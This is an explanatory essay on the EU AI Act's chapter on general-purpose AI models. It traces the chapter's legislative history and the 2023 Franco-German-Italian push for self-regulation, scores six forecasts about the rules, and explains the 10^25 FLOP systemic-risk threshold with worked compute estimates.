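# How predictions about the EU AI Act's rules for frontier AI models held up

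## The Act's rules for general-purpose models and what people forecast about them

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. It has been in force since 1 August 2024 and binds companies in all 27 member states without separate national laws. Most of the Act deals with AI products and their uses. It bans a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and sets conditions for others, such as using software to sift job applications. Chapter V covers general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and be built into many products. The best-known examples are the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The chapter applies to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

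The EU AI Act was the first law of its breadth to put binding duties on the developers of the most capable models. From 2022 on, people made strong and often opposite forecasts about those duties, with some expecting lobbyists to get rid of them and others expecting the rest of the world to adopt them. By December 2026, many of these forecasts can be checked, but checking them fairly means knowing what the chapter on general-purpose models requires, whom it applies to and when it began to apply. Several forecasts that people still quote are about a different part of the Act.

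### How the EU makes a law

With few exceptions, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, may write the first draft of an EU law. The draft then goes to the Council of the EU, which represents the governments of the member states, and the European Parliament, which represents citizens. Each may change the draft, but both must agree on an identical text (Del Monte, 2021, *Understanding trilogue*). According to the Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure*, the procedure allows up to three rounds of examination, called readings, but more than 85 per cent of laws pass at the first reading or early in the second.

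They pass that early largely because of trilogues, informal meetings in which negotiators for the Parliament and the Council, with the Commission taking part, bargain until they agree on one text. The Parliament and the Council must then formally approve it. The outcome of a trilogue is hard to forecast because the bargaining is private, although each side's starting position is public. In 2023, outsiders had to guess the outcome from position papers and leaks.

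The AI Act took a little over three years to go from proposal to publication. The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021. The Council settled its position in December 2022 and the Parliament in June 2023, and trilogues between June and December 2023 ended in a provisional deal. According to *Artificial intelligence act* (Madiega, 2024), a briefing for members of the Parliament, the Parliament adopted the text in March 2024 and the Council in May, both signed it on 13 June, and it appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July. An amending law must go through the same process. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which changed the Act in July 2026, began as a Commission proposal in November 2025.

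### Why the first draft left the models out

The 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models because it regulated AI by use. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, describes the principle that the law should address the risks of a use rather than the technology itself. A system that screens job applicants could do real damage and would face strict obligations, while a spam filter would face none. The draft sorted AI systems into banned practices, high-risk uses, uses that require some transparency (such as chatbots), and everything else. A model without a particular purpose did not fit any of these categories because it had no specific use to classify.

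Some people saw the gap early. In Madiega's collection of responses to the draft, the European Enterprises Alliance, a business group, complained that companies offering general-purpose interfaces or open-source models could not tell what their obligations would be if a customer put the model to a high-risk use. The Big Data Value Association, an industry body, asked how the law would treat pre-trained components from other manufacturers. Governments had noticed too. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Parliament's negotiating position on the artificial intelligence act* (2023), the Council's position of December 2022 would have imposed some requirements on general-purpose AI, but left them to implementing acts, which are detailed rules that the Commission adopts after a law has passed. The Council adopted that position the month after OpenAI released ChatGPT, which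 was too soon for 27 governments to have negotiated a text of that size in response.

ChatGPT made the issue more urgent. In March 2023, Politico's *ChatGPT broke the EU plan to regulate AI* (Volpicelli, 2023) reported that the chatbot was forcing lawmakers to rework their plans. The Parliament's committees had meant to vote on 26 April but postponed the vote so that members could rethink the text, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, emergence of new artificial intelligence systems such as ChatGPT*. In *Europe’s first AI rules* (2023), an Associated Press story published that May in The Christian Science Monitor, Dragoș Tudorache, who was leading the Parliament's work on the Act with Brando Benifei, recalled that ChatGPT "kind of boom, exploded" and that this had ended doubts about whether to cover such systems. The committees added duties for "foundation models", then the usual term for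 large models trained on broad collections of data, and approved the package by 84 votes to 7 with 12 abstentions.

Uuk disputes the popular account that a chatbot surprised the negotiators and proved that regulators always lag one product behind. The Council's text partly supports him, but the Associated Press story describes lawmakers who, before ChatGPT, were unsure how to deal with general-purpose systems or whether they needed to. The institutions seem to have known of the problem and had a placeholder for it, but wrote actual duties only once the public was using ChatGPT.

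The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) summarizes the Act as regulating AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities.

### What developers owe

The Act's word for a developer that brings a model to market is "provider", and providers of general-purpose models come in two tiers. The wider tier takes in all of them. Article 53 gives each provider four duties:

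- It must keep up-to-date technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can ask for it, and so can national authorities.
- It must give the companies that build products on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, and to meet their own obligations under the Act.
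- It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. In particular, it has to detect and respect the notices with which rights holders keep their works out of data mining.
- It must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content on which it trained the model, using a template from the AI Office.

These four duties don't limit what a model can do, so a provider could meet all of them with a model that should not be released. Providers of open models are exempt from the first two duties if the licence lets anyone use, modify and pass on the model, and if they publish the weights (the trained parameters) along with information on architecture and usage. They still need a copyright policy and a training summary. Under Article 54, providers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it, again with an exception for open models.

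The second tier is for models with systemic risk, which the European Commission explains as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models of the day, or from others with an equivalent impact. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists harms that include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over an AI, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this tier once its training has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the Commission can also designate models. Open models lose their exemptions in this tier.

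Article 55 adds four duties for these providers. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to bring out dangerous behaviour. They must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level from developing, selling or using the model. They must also track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, and provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and the hardware it runs on. The Act defines a serious incident as a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of the EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

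The rest of Article 55 is much less concrete. "Adequate" cybersecurity could mean a great deal or very little, and the article does not specify how many tests a provider must run or the level of risk at which it must stop. This vagueness helps explain how informed people could read the same text and forecast either a very heavy burden or almost no effect. A voluntary code of practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply, added the detail in July 2025.

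### Three dates for the models

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current text, shows that the duties in Chapter V applied from 2 August 2025. The only provision delayed was Article 101, which lets the Commission fine providers of general-purpose models.

Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. For the year before that, companies had legal obligations, but the AI Office could not punish those that ignored them. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a note by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, describes how the Office spent that year supporting providers, receiving information and holding what it calls technical compliance dialogues. The Office gained the power to formally demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrections and impose fines only in August 2026. The absence of fines in spring 2026 therefore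 followed from the law's timetable and is not evidence of whether the Office was timid.

The last date, 2 August 2027, is the deadline for providers to bring models they placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025 into line with the Act. In December 2026, a company can therefore have one model that must already comply and another that does not yet have to, depending only on when each came out. GPT-4, which powered ChatGPT in 2023, belongs to the older group, while a model that first reached Europe in the autumn of 2025 had no grace period. Wilson Sonsini's lawyers advise providers to assess each model separately and record their reasons.

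### High-risk systems are a separate matter

In the Act, "high-risk" describes products that do a sensitive job, however simple the technology inside them. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page lists CV-sorting software, exam scoring, credit scoring and AI in robot-assisted surgery as examples. The phrase causes confusion because it sounds as though it describes the most powerful models.

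Suppose a software firm uses a general-purpose model to build a tool that ranks job applicants. The tool is a high-risk system, so the firm must meet requirements for risk management, data quality and human oversight before selling it. The model's developer must comply with Article 53, and also with Article 55 if the model is among the most capable. The two sets of rules are linked by the second duty in Article 53, which requires the developer to give the firm the information about the model that it needs to assess its tool. Otherwise they are separate, with different supervisors and timetables.

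| | General-purpose models | High-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the rules | The model's general abilities, with extra duties for the most capable | The job the product does, such as hiring, credit or medical care |
| Core duties | Documentation, copyright policy, training summary; for the top tier also evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity | Risk management, testing, data quality, human oversight and a conformity check before sale |
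| Main supervisor | AI Office | National authorities |
| Where the practical detail comes from | Code of practice of July 2025 | Technical standards, most of them unfinished in October 2026 |
| When the rules apply | From 2 August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products |

The differences in practical detail shown in the table largely explain the differences in dates. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the European Parliamentary Research Service counts only one published standard by October 2026. The Digital Omnibus cited that delay when it postponed the high-risk rules, which had been due to apply from August 2026. The dates for models did not change. Headlines saying that Brussels has delayed the AI Act are therefore accurate only for the high-risk rules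 in the right-hand column.

Older predictions have the same problem. In 2021 the Centre for Data Innovation, which Madiega describes as representing large online platforms, estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and cut investment in AI by almost 20 per cent. Economists at the Centre for European Policy Studies and elsewhere immediately disputed the figure. The estimate was for a draft that contained no model rules, so it can't be used to confirm or refute claims about what Chapter V costs. Some early warnings about weak enforcement were also about other parts of the Act. The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2021 that most providers of high-risk systems would be able to certify themselves. That was a serious objection to the high-risk rules, but it has no bearing on whether the AI Office will act against the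 developer of a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time).

### Six forecasts and four verdicts

The forecasts about the model rules themselves come down to six, and each had identifiable people behind it.

1. Lobbying would remove the binding duties. In November 2023 Fortune (2023) described the Act as faltering in the home stretch after Germany, France and Italy rejected binding rules for foundation models, and Politico, as GZERO Media relates, suggested that the move could end progress on the Act altogether.
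2. The technical threshold would soon be obsolete. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, questioned how future-proof the rules were; the legal scholar Philipp Hacker thought the line of 10^25 operations too high to begin with.
3. The rules would cripple open models. An early form of this worry came from Martin Ebers and fellow legal scholars, who warned in 2021 of over-regulation and asked lawmakers to exempt open-source software.
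4. The duties would come late. In May 2023 Frederico Oliveira Da Silva of the European consumer organisation BEUC thought that companies might push for two to three years to prepare instead of one and a half to two.
5. Nobody would enforce them. Gstrein and colleagues had doubts on this score as well, and Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, still treated it as undecided, days before the powers began, whether the Act would amount to more than obligations on paper.
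6. The world would copy them. The Associated Press wrote in 2023 that the Act could become the de facto global standard. By May 2025 Csernatoni (2025), in *The EU’s AI Power Play*, was warning that the EU's own turn to deregulation put its credibility as a setter of norms at risk.

Each forecast gets one of four verdicts. A forecast held if what it described happened, in the sense its author meant and within the time its author gave or implied. It partly held if this happened for only some of the rules or companies, or in a weaker form. It failed if the time ran out before it happened or if events went the other way. It is still open if the time has not run out, or if the evidence needed to settle it does not exist by December 2026.

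Most forecasters wrote "could" or "might", left out a date and referred to "the AI Act" in general, which makes their predictions hard to test. It helps to check a prediction's exact wording, the date by which it should have come true, and what would have counted against it.

The claim that the Act could become the global standard cannot be proved wrong, because "could" is consistent with any outcome. But the Associated Press also gave a mechanism that can be tested, namely that companies might find it easier to follow the EU's rules everywhere than to make different products for different regions. A developer that applies its EU safety procedures worldwide is evidence for this, while one that offers Europe a separate version or keeps a model out of Europe is evidence against it. In TU Delft's *EU sets the standard for "human-centred" AI*, Tudorache did not go so far as to expect a worldwide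 standard, but thought the Act would "certainly influence how other countries set parameters". One foreign statute with borrowed definitions would satisfy that prediction, so it deserves less credit if it comes true.

Oliveira Da Silva spoke of companies asking for more time, which is a claim about lobbying, not a prediction that they would get it. Anyone who cites him as having foreseen a delay needs to show which rules were postponed and when. A postponement of the high-risk rules is not evidence that the rules for general-purpose models were delayed.

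Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had just called on the Commission to use its new powers, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement were likely to set the tone for years. Six months from 2 August 2026 is early February 2027, so by her timeline a lack of fines in December 2026 is worth noting but still too early to hold against the AI Office.

Touzet's case also raises the problem that a warning can prevent what it forecasts, which no check removes. She was campaigning, as were several of the others, and people who issue warnings usually hope to be wrong. If a warning about lobbying persuades enough members of the Parliament to defend the rules, the forecast turns out wrong because people acted on it.

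## The 2023 attempt by France, Germany and Italy to remove binding rules

The forecast that lobbying would remove the duties on model developers was closest to coming true in November 2023. That summer the European Parliament had decided to demand rules for every foundation model. In the autumn the governments of France, Germany and Italy turned against such binding rules, and for about three weeks people close to the talks doubted that the Act would pass.

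### The Parliament's draft of June 2023

The Parliament adopted its negotiating text on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the Parliament's summary of the vote. EUR-Lex, the EU's database of legal texts, carries the article on foundation models, Article 28b. Before releasing such a model, a developer had to:

- show through design, testing and analysis that it had identified and reduced foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks it could not remove;
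- use only datasets that it had examined for suitability and bias;
- reach "appropriate levels" of performance, predictability, interpretability, safety, cybersecurity and corrigibility (how readily people can correct the model), assessed by methods such as evaluation with independent experts;
- reduce energy use and waste, once the relevant standards existed;
- write documentation for the companies building on the model and keep it for ten years, run a quality management system, and enter the model in an EU database.

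Developers of generative models also had to disclose that output came from an AI, build in safeguards against illegal content, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on.

These obligations applied equally to all developers, so a start-up that released its model under an open-source licence had the same duties as OpenAI did for GPT-4. Developers also had to reach appropriate levels of qualities that had no agreed measure, especially interpretability. Critics attacked both features over the following months.

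### What the companies wanted

Companies had been lobbying over the text for more than a year by then. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) draws on Commission records that Time magazine obtained through freedom of information requests. Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022, and in September the company sent a seven-page white paper. OpenAI feared that the law would treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk by default. It asked lawmakers to drop an amendment that would have put text and image generators in that class if people could mistake their output for human work. The Parliament's June 2023 text no longer included the amendment. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, said OpenAI got what it had asked for.

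The records do not establish that OpenAI's request caused the amendment to disappear, because Microsoft and Google had also pressed officials to put the burden on companies that apply a model to a risky use. OpenAI also told Time that it supported a separate category for foundation models, so in 2022 and early 2023 it was asking for lighter duties rather than no duties. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply, but he soon took the remark back.

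European business leaders took a harder line in an open letter, *Artificial Intelligence: Europe's chance to rejoin the technological avant-garde*, published on 30 June 2023, two weeks after the Parliament's vote. Communications Today reported that more than 160 executives signed it, from companies including Renault and Meta. The signatories warned that the draft would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty, and objected that it would regulate foundation models heavily regardless of how people used them. Five months later, the French, German and Italian governments based their case on the same objection.

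Two young European developers had particular access to those governments. David Meyer of Fortune (2023, *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*) pointed out that Germany's government championed Aleph Alpha, which was backed by SAP and Bosch. In France, Mistral's lobbying was led by its co-founder Cédric O, who had been Emmanuel Macron's digital economy minister until 2022. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) also attributed the governments' change of position to pressure from domestic AI companies. Both accounts infer the motive from personal connections and commercial interests, which is reasonable but weaker evidence than a record like the one Time had for OpenAI.

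Not all businesses wanted the rules removed. According to AI4People's *The AI Act and the defense of the public good* (2023), the European Digital SME Alliance, which represents 45,000 members, wanted the law to cover foundation models. So did much of the creative sector, which wanted to know what developers had trained on. Small firms wanted the law to put duties on model developers because otherwise the firms building products on those models would carry the whole cost of compliance. Those firms often cannot see how the developer trained or tested the model.

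### The breakdown and the joint paper

Spain held the Council's rotating presidency in the second half of 2023 and so negotiated for the member states. Its compromise set basic transparency and documentation requirements for all foundation models and stricter requirements for the most powerful. *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Bareis, 2023) lists testing for security bypasses before release and outside audits afterwards among the stricter requirements. By the end of October, the negotiators seemed to have reached a consensus.

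Talks broke down on Friday 10 November 2023. France, with German support, wanted the approach to foundation models withdrawn, and the Parliament's negotiators reportedly ended the meeting early. About a week later, France, Germany and Italy circulated a two-page joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), which proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct".

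The scheme required only that each developer publish a model card, a short document describing how a model works and what its limits are. The governments' examples of its content were the number of parameters, the intended use, and the results of bias studies and red-teaming (adversarial testing). They said an AI governance body could help write guidelines and check the cards. There would be no sanctions at first, but the EU could introduce them after an impact assessment if developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules and did not correct themselves during an observation period. The governments also rejected dividing foundation models into two tiers.

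The Parliament rejected the proposal. Axel Voss, a German conservative who worked on the Act, wrote that members could not accept it, and that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, which the Parliament was already asking for. An anonymous Parliament official told Euractiv (2023) that the paper was "a declaration of war". A technical meeting on 27 November ended without progress on foundation models, according to Agence Europe's *'AI Act', European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

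### The case for regulating uses

The governments' main argument was that risk comes from what people do with an AI system. The 2021 draft rested on the same principle, so they could fairly claim to be defending the Act's original logic against a late addition. They also objected to writing "un-tested norms" into law. This was a serious objection in 2023, because nobody knew much about how to measure the qualities that the Parliament wanted developers to guarantee.

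The argument is weakest where a risk does not depend on a particular use. A model that can help someone write malicious software has that ability in every product built on it, and a company that rents access to the model cannot inspect the training data or retrain the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* also rejected the comparison with other products, which the law regulates only in the form that reaches the user, and pointed out that companies such as OpenAI charge for access to their models. The disagreement is about who can reduce a given risk. A firm that builds a hiring tool can do a good deal to reduce its bias, but only the model's developer can reduce the risk from dangerous knowledge inside the model.

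In AI4People's *Urging the Approval of the EU AI Act* (2023), an open letter of 26 November to Macron, Giorgia Meloni and Olaf Scholz, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and other academics raised a separate objection to self-regulation. They argued that codes written by companies reward whoever invests least in them, and that a patchwork of codes would leave firms unsure whether they could sell their products. The second was an argument about legal certainty, which the governments had also invoked.

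It is easier to understand why the three governments wanted to protect European developers than why they opposed the tiers, which would have spared Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Under the Spanish compromise, small companies would have owed little, since the heavier duties fell on the most powerful models, most of which were American. Open Future's *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* made a similar point about open-source developers, arguing that they would not be put at a structural disadvantage. The three governments' paper gives no reason for opposing the tiers.

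### Forecasts from November 2023

In *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Voss's digital policy adviser Kai Zenner recalled at a conference that when he left the room on 10 November, he would have given the Act "maybe 0% or 10% chance" of passing. By the following Wednesday, he put the chance of it passing before the June 2024 European elections at 50-50. Such a large change in five days suggests that even an insider's estimates were not very reliable. Tudorache, who was negotiating for the Parliament, was more confident and said at the same conference that he was "convinced we'll find a way".

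On 21 November the German news service Table.Media predicted that the Council would have no qualified majority for statutory rules on foundation models. A qualified majority takes at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population, and blocking one takes at least four governments. The prediction was plausible because Germany, France and Italy have close to half the population and needed only one more government. It was wrong, as the Council adopted a text with binding rules the following May.

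Journalists and lawyers mostly worried about time. On 27 November Meyer thought the chances of the talks slipping into 2024 were "pretty high", and added that the elections would make 2024 a bad year for careful lawmaking. Taylor Wessing's lawyers wrote that day that the three governments' U-turn could jeopardise the entire Act. In the one contrary forecast, Reuters reported that the joint paper was expected to speed up the negotiations (*Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation*, Inquirer, 2023). A deal followed within three weeks, but on terms the joint paper had ruled out.

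Campaigners spoke in more alarming and less testable terms. Amnesty International warned in the heading of its statement that the three governments "risk unravelling" the negotiations. AI experts wrote to the German government on 28 November that, if the law no longer covered foundation models, "a weakened or failed AI Act would be regarded as a historic failure" (quoted in Bareis). They judged that outcome without saying how likely it was, so nobody can score their statement as a prediction. A Euronews report of 29 November had a similarly alarmed title, *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists* (Davies, 2023). Davies also reported that more than two-thirds of respondents supported regulating foundation models in a YouGov poll commissioned by Control AI, a group that campaigns for such rules.

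Some of the warnings exaggerated what the governments had proposed. The Future of Life Institute described the plan as exempting foundation models "from regulation entirely", and Bareis wrote that it amounted to lofty principles without any external check or sanction. The governments' paper did include a compulsory model card, a possible check by a public body and a route to later sanctions, though all three were weak and the sanctions might never have come.

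### The December deal

The Commission and the Spanish presidency produced the text that broke the deadlock. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note to the member states' ambassadors dated 28 November, has most of the structure of today's Chapter V. It replaced "foundation models" with "general-purpose AI models", put documentation and copyright duties on all of them, added duties for models with systemic risk, and let developers show compliance by following a code of practice. The presidency told the governments that the text contained "only very limited obligations". In a footnote, it promised to mention model cards, which the joint paper had proposed.

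Negotiators met on 6 December and reached a provisional deal on the night of 8 to 9 December. The November note would have required every developer to evaluate its model, but the adopted law requires this only of developers of models with systemic risk. The law also moved the duty to mark AI-generated content from the model to the systems that produce it. But it lowered the computing threshold for systemic risk from 10^26 operations to 10^25, so the stricter duties apply to more models than the presidency had proposed.

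France's government kept objecting after the deal, but a blocking minority never formed. The ambassadors endorsed the text in February 2024, and the Parliament approved it on 13 March.

### Three texts side by side

The law can be compared with both the Parliament's opening position and the joint paper.

| | Parliament, June 2023 | Joint paper, November 2023 | AI Act as adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
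| Structure | One set of duties for every foundation model | One light set of duties for every foundation model | Basic duties for all general-purpose models, more for the most capable |
| Documentation | Extensive, for downstream companies; kept for ten years | Model card | Technical documentation for the authorities and information for downstream companies |
| Reducing risks | Every developer | No duty | Only for models with systemic risk |
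| Testing | Every developer | Results go into the model card | Only for models with systemic risk |
| Training data | Checks for suitability and bias; generative models also need a summary of copyrighted material | No duty | Copyright policy and public summary of training content |
| Serious incidents | No reporting duty in the article | Companies can report breaches of the code | Reports to the AI Office, for models with systemic risk |
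| Energy | Measure it and reduce it | No duty | No duty to reduce it |
| Registration | Every model, in an EU database | None | Notice to the Commission, for models with systemic risk |
| Open models | No exemption | No exemption | Exempt from documentation duties unless they carry systemic risk |
| Role of codes | None in the article | The main instrument | A voluntary way to show compliance with legal duties |
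| Sanctions | Legal duties from the start | None at first, possible later | Fines, from August 2026 |

For an ordinary model, the law is much closer to the joint paper than to the Parliament's draft. The developer has to write documentation, as it would have done with the joint paper's model cards, but does not have to assess or reduce risks. The law also drops the Parliament's proposed duties on bias in training data, quality management and energy. The exception is copyright, where the Parliament wanted a summary only for generative models and only of protected material, while the law requires every developer to provide a summary of all training content.

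The Parliament kept much more of its draft for the most capable models. The June draft already contained every duty in Article 55 except the reporting of serious incidents. Article 55 covers a narrower range of risks than the draft did, addressing large-scale harm at EU level instead of every foreseeable risk to health or rights.

France, Germany and Italy made two gains. Few models anywhere had passed the threshold at the end of 2023, so most European developers faced little more than paperwork under the two-tier system, which the three governments had opposed. The governments also gained the code, which lets companies help write the detailed rules that apply to them.

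### Did the lobbying forecast fail?

On a simple reading, the forecast that binding duties would be dropped failed, because the Act contains them, along with a central supervisor and fines. Every prediction that the law would collapse or not pass before the elections also failed. The Parliament's negotiators held out on the point the three governments cared about most, whether the law would bind model developers at all.

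The forecast arguably held in part, because the substance of the duties moved into a voluntary code. Article 55 is vague and the code supplies the detail, so a weak code would make the law weak. The first year, when nobody could fine developers, also resembles the observation period the governments had proposed.

The Act resembles the joint paper only to a limited extent. Under the joint paper, sanctions would have come only if regulators found repeated breaches and then made the case for a new system of penalties. Under the Act, the power to fine began on a fixed date. A company that refuses to sign the code must still meet all the obligations in Articles 53 and 55 and show by other means that it complies. The European Parliamentary Research Service notes that even signing does not give a developer a legal presumption of conformity. Only harmonised standards, which the EU's standards bodies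 write, do that, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models.

The forecast that lobbying would remove the binding duties therefore failed. The more modest prediction in November 2023 that lobbying would reduce them was largely right. Taylor Wessing's lawyers wrote that the Commission's compromise kept the tiers but weakened the rules overall, and for the great majority of models the rules were weaker than in the Parliament's June draft.

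## The computing threshold for systemic risk

The December 2023 deal reserved the heavier duties for the most capable models, so the Act needed a way to identify them. The negotiators chose the amount of computing used in training and set the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point.

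Critics forecast that the threshold would soon be obsolete, but for opposite reasons. Some expected computing to become so plentiful that the threshold would cover far too many models. Others expected developers to build very capable models that used too little computing to reach it. Raising the threshold would reduce the first problem but worsen the second, and lowering it would do the reverse.

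### How the rule works

According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which has the text as amended in July 2026, a model counts as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which evaluators judge with technical tools such as benchmarks (standard tests of ability). It also counts if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities.

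According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, the models classed as posing systemic risk may change as the technology advances and society adapts to it. Most of the problems with the computing threshold arise because this class changes with the frontier, while the threshold used to identify it stays fixed until the Commission changes it.

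The total includes the computing used for all activities meant to make a model more capable before deployment, according to Recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act. These activities include pre-training (the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text), generating synthetic data, and fine-tuning (adjusting the model afterwards). The computing that customers use to run the finished model does not count.

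Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition for systemic risk or learning that it will, so the duty can begin before the model exists. *Recital 112*, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, explains that training takes a lot of planning and that companies allocate the computing in advance. A company that has reserved enough chips for 3 × 10^25 operations therefore knows before training starts that it will exceed the threshold.

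When a provider notifies the Commission, it may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. A company that used its computing to train a video generator, for example, might argue that the model cannot write code or answer questions about chemistry. If the provider does not substantiate its argument, the Commission rejects it and the model stays classified as posing systemic risk.

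If the Commission learns of a model that a company should have reported but didn't, it may designate the model itself. It may also designate models below the computing threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria it must consider. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII*, these include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, the computing used in training, the kinds of input and output the model handles, its benchmark results, its reach among businesses and its number of registered users. The Commission says in its answers to common questions that a model's autonomy or use of tools can also decide whether it is designated.

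A company that disagrees with a designation must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of the models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

Article 51 also requires the Commission to change the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. It does this by delegated act, which it adopts by itself, without a new trilogue. The Parliament or the Council can block the act but not rewrite it. Recital 111, in Mishcon de Reya's copy, calls 10^25 an "initial threshold" that should change over time and be used alongside benchmarks.

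The drafters therefore expected the threshold to go out of date, and anyone who forecast in 2024 that 10^25 would not last shared their expectation. The forecast is a real test only if it means that the Commission would not update the threshold quickly enough.

Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act builds uncertainty into the law instead of resolving it, and makes systemic risk a flexible legal category. This criticism applies more to the Commission's designation of models than to the computing threshold, because a company can calculate whether it will pass 10^25 operations but not whether the Commission will find its model equivalent to the best ones.

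### The guidelines of July 2025

Two weeks before the duties began to apply, the European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). They dealt mainly with the lower end of the computing scale, where the Act had left companies unsure whether their models counted as general-purpose. Critics had found the Act's definition of general-purpose models vague.

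The Commission concluded that it could not feasibly list the exact characteristics of a general-purpose model, according to a legal blog post, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). It chose a simpler test, summarised in *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (SCL, 2025). A model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video. A weather-forecasting model would not count even with ten times that computing, because it generates none of these.

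The Commission's consultation draft had suggested a threshold of 10^22 for the lower tier, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick. The tenfold increase spared many smaller developers, but the tier is still large. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by the research institute Epoch AI, counted at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 in May 2025.

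The guidelines also had to settle who is responsible when one company adapts another's model, which happens far more often than training one from scratch. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* explains that a company may become a provider if modifying the model takes more than one-third of the computing used for the original. It may then also have to meet the obligations for systemic risk.

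A company modifying a model often does not know how much computation was used to train the original. In that case, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the limit is a third of 10^25 operations if the original model carries systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 if it does not.

These limits are generous. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, so a company could use another 1.2 × 10^25 to modify it and remain under the one-third limit. That alone exceeds the Act's threshold for systemic risk. Ordinary fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of this, so in practice nearly all the responsibility stays with the original developer. The rule's weakness is that it measures a change by the computing used, and removing a model's safeguards can take very little.

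The guidelines are not legally binding, as CADE points out, but they are the interpretation on which the AI Office bases its enforcement.

### Working out the total for two models

Developers seldom publish their totals. For a language model, however, outsiders can make a good estimate if they know how many parameters it has and how many tokens (words or pieces of words) its developer trained it on:

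training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations the computer performs per parameter for each token. Running the model forward to make a prediction takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working backward to find out how each parameter should change to improve the prediction takes about twice as many operations, which adds four.

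Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. At six floating-point operations per parameter per token, that comes to about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Epoch AI, which maintains a list of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, gives the same figure and rates it as a high-precision estimate.

DeepSeek-V3, by the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a "mixture of experts", a model made of many blocks that sends each token through only a few of them. Only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters are active for any one token, so the formula uses 37 billion as the parameter count. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the result is 6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

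| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in total | 405 billion | 671 billion |
| Parameters active per token | 405 billion | 37 billion |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| Estimated training computation | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Compared with the 10^25 line | Almost four times over | One-third of the way |

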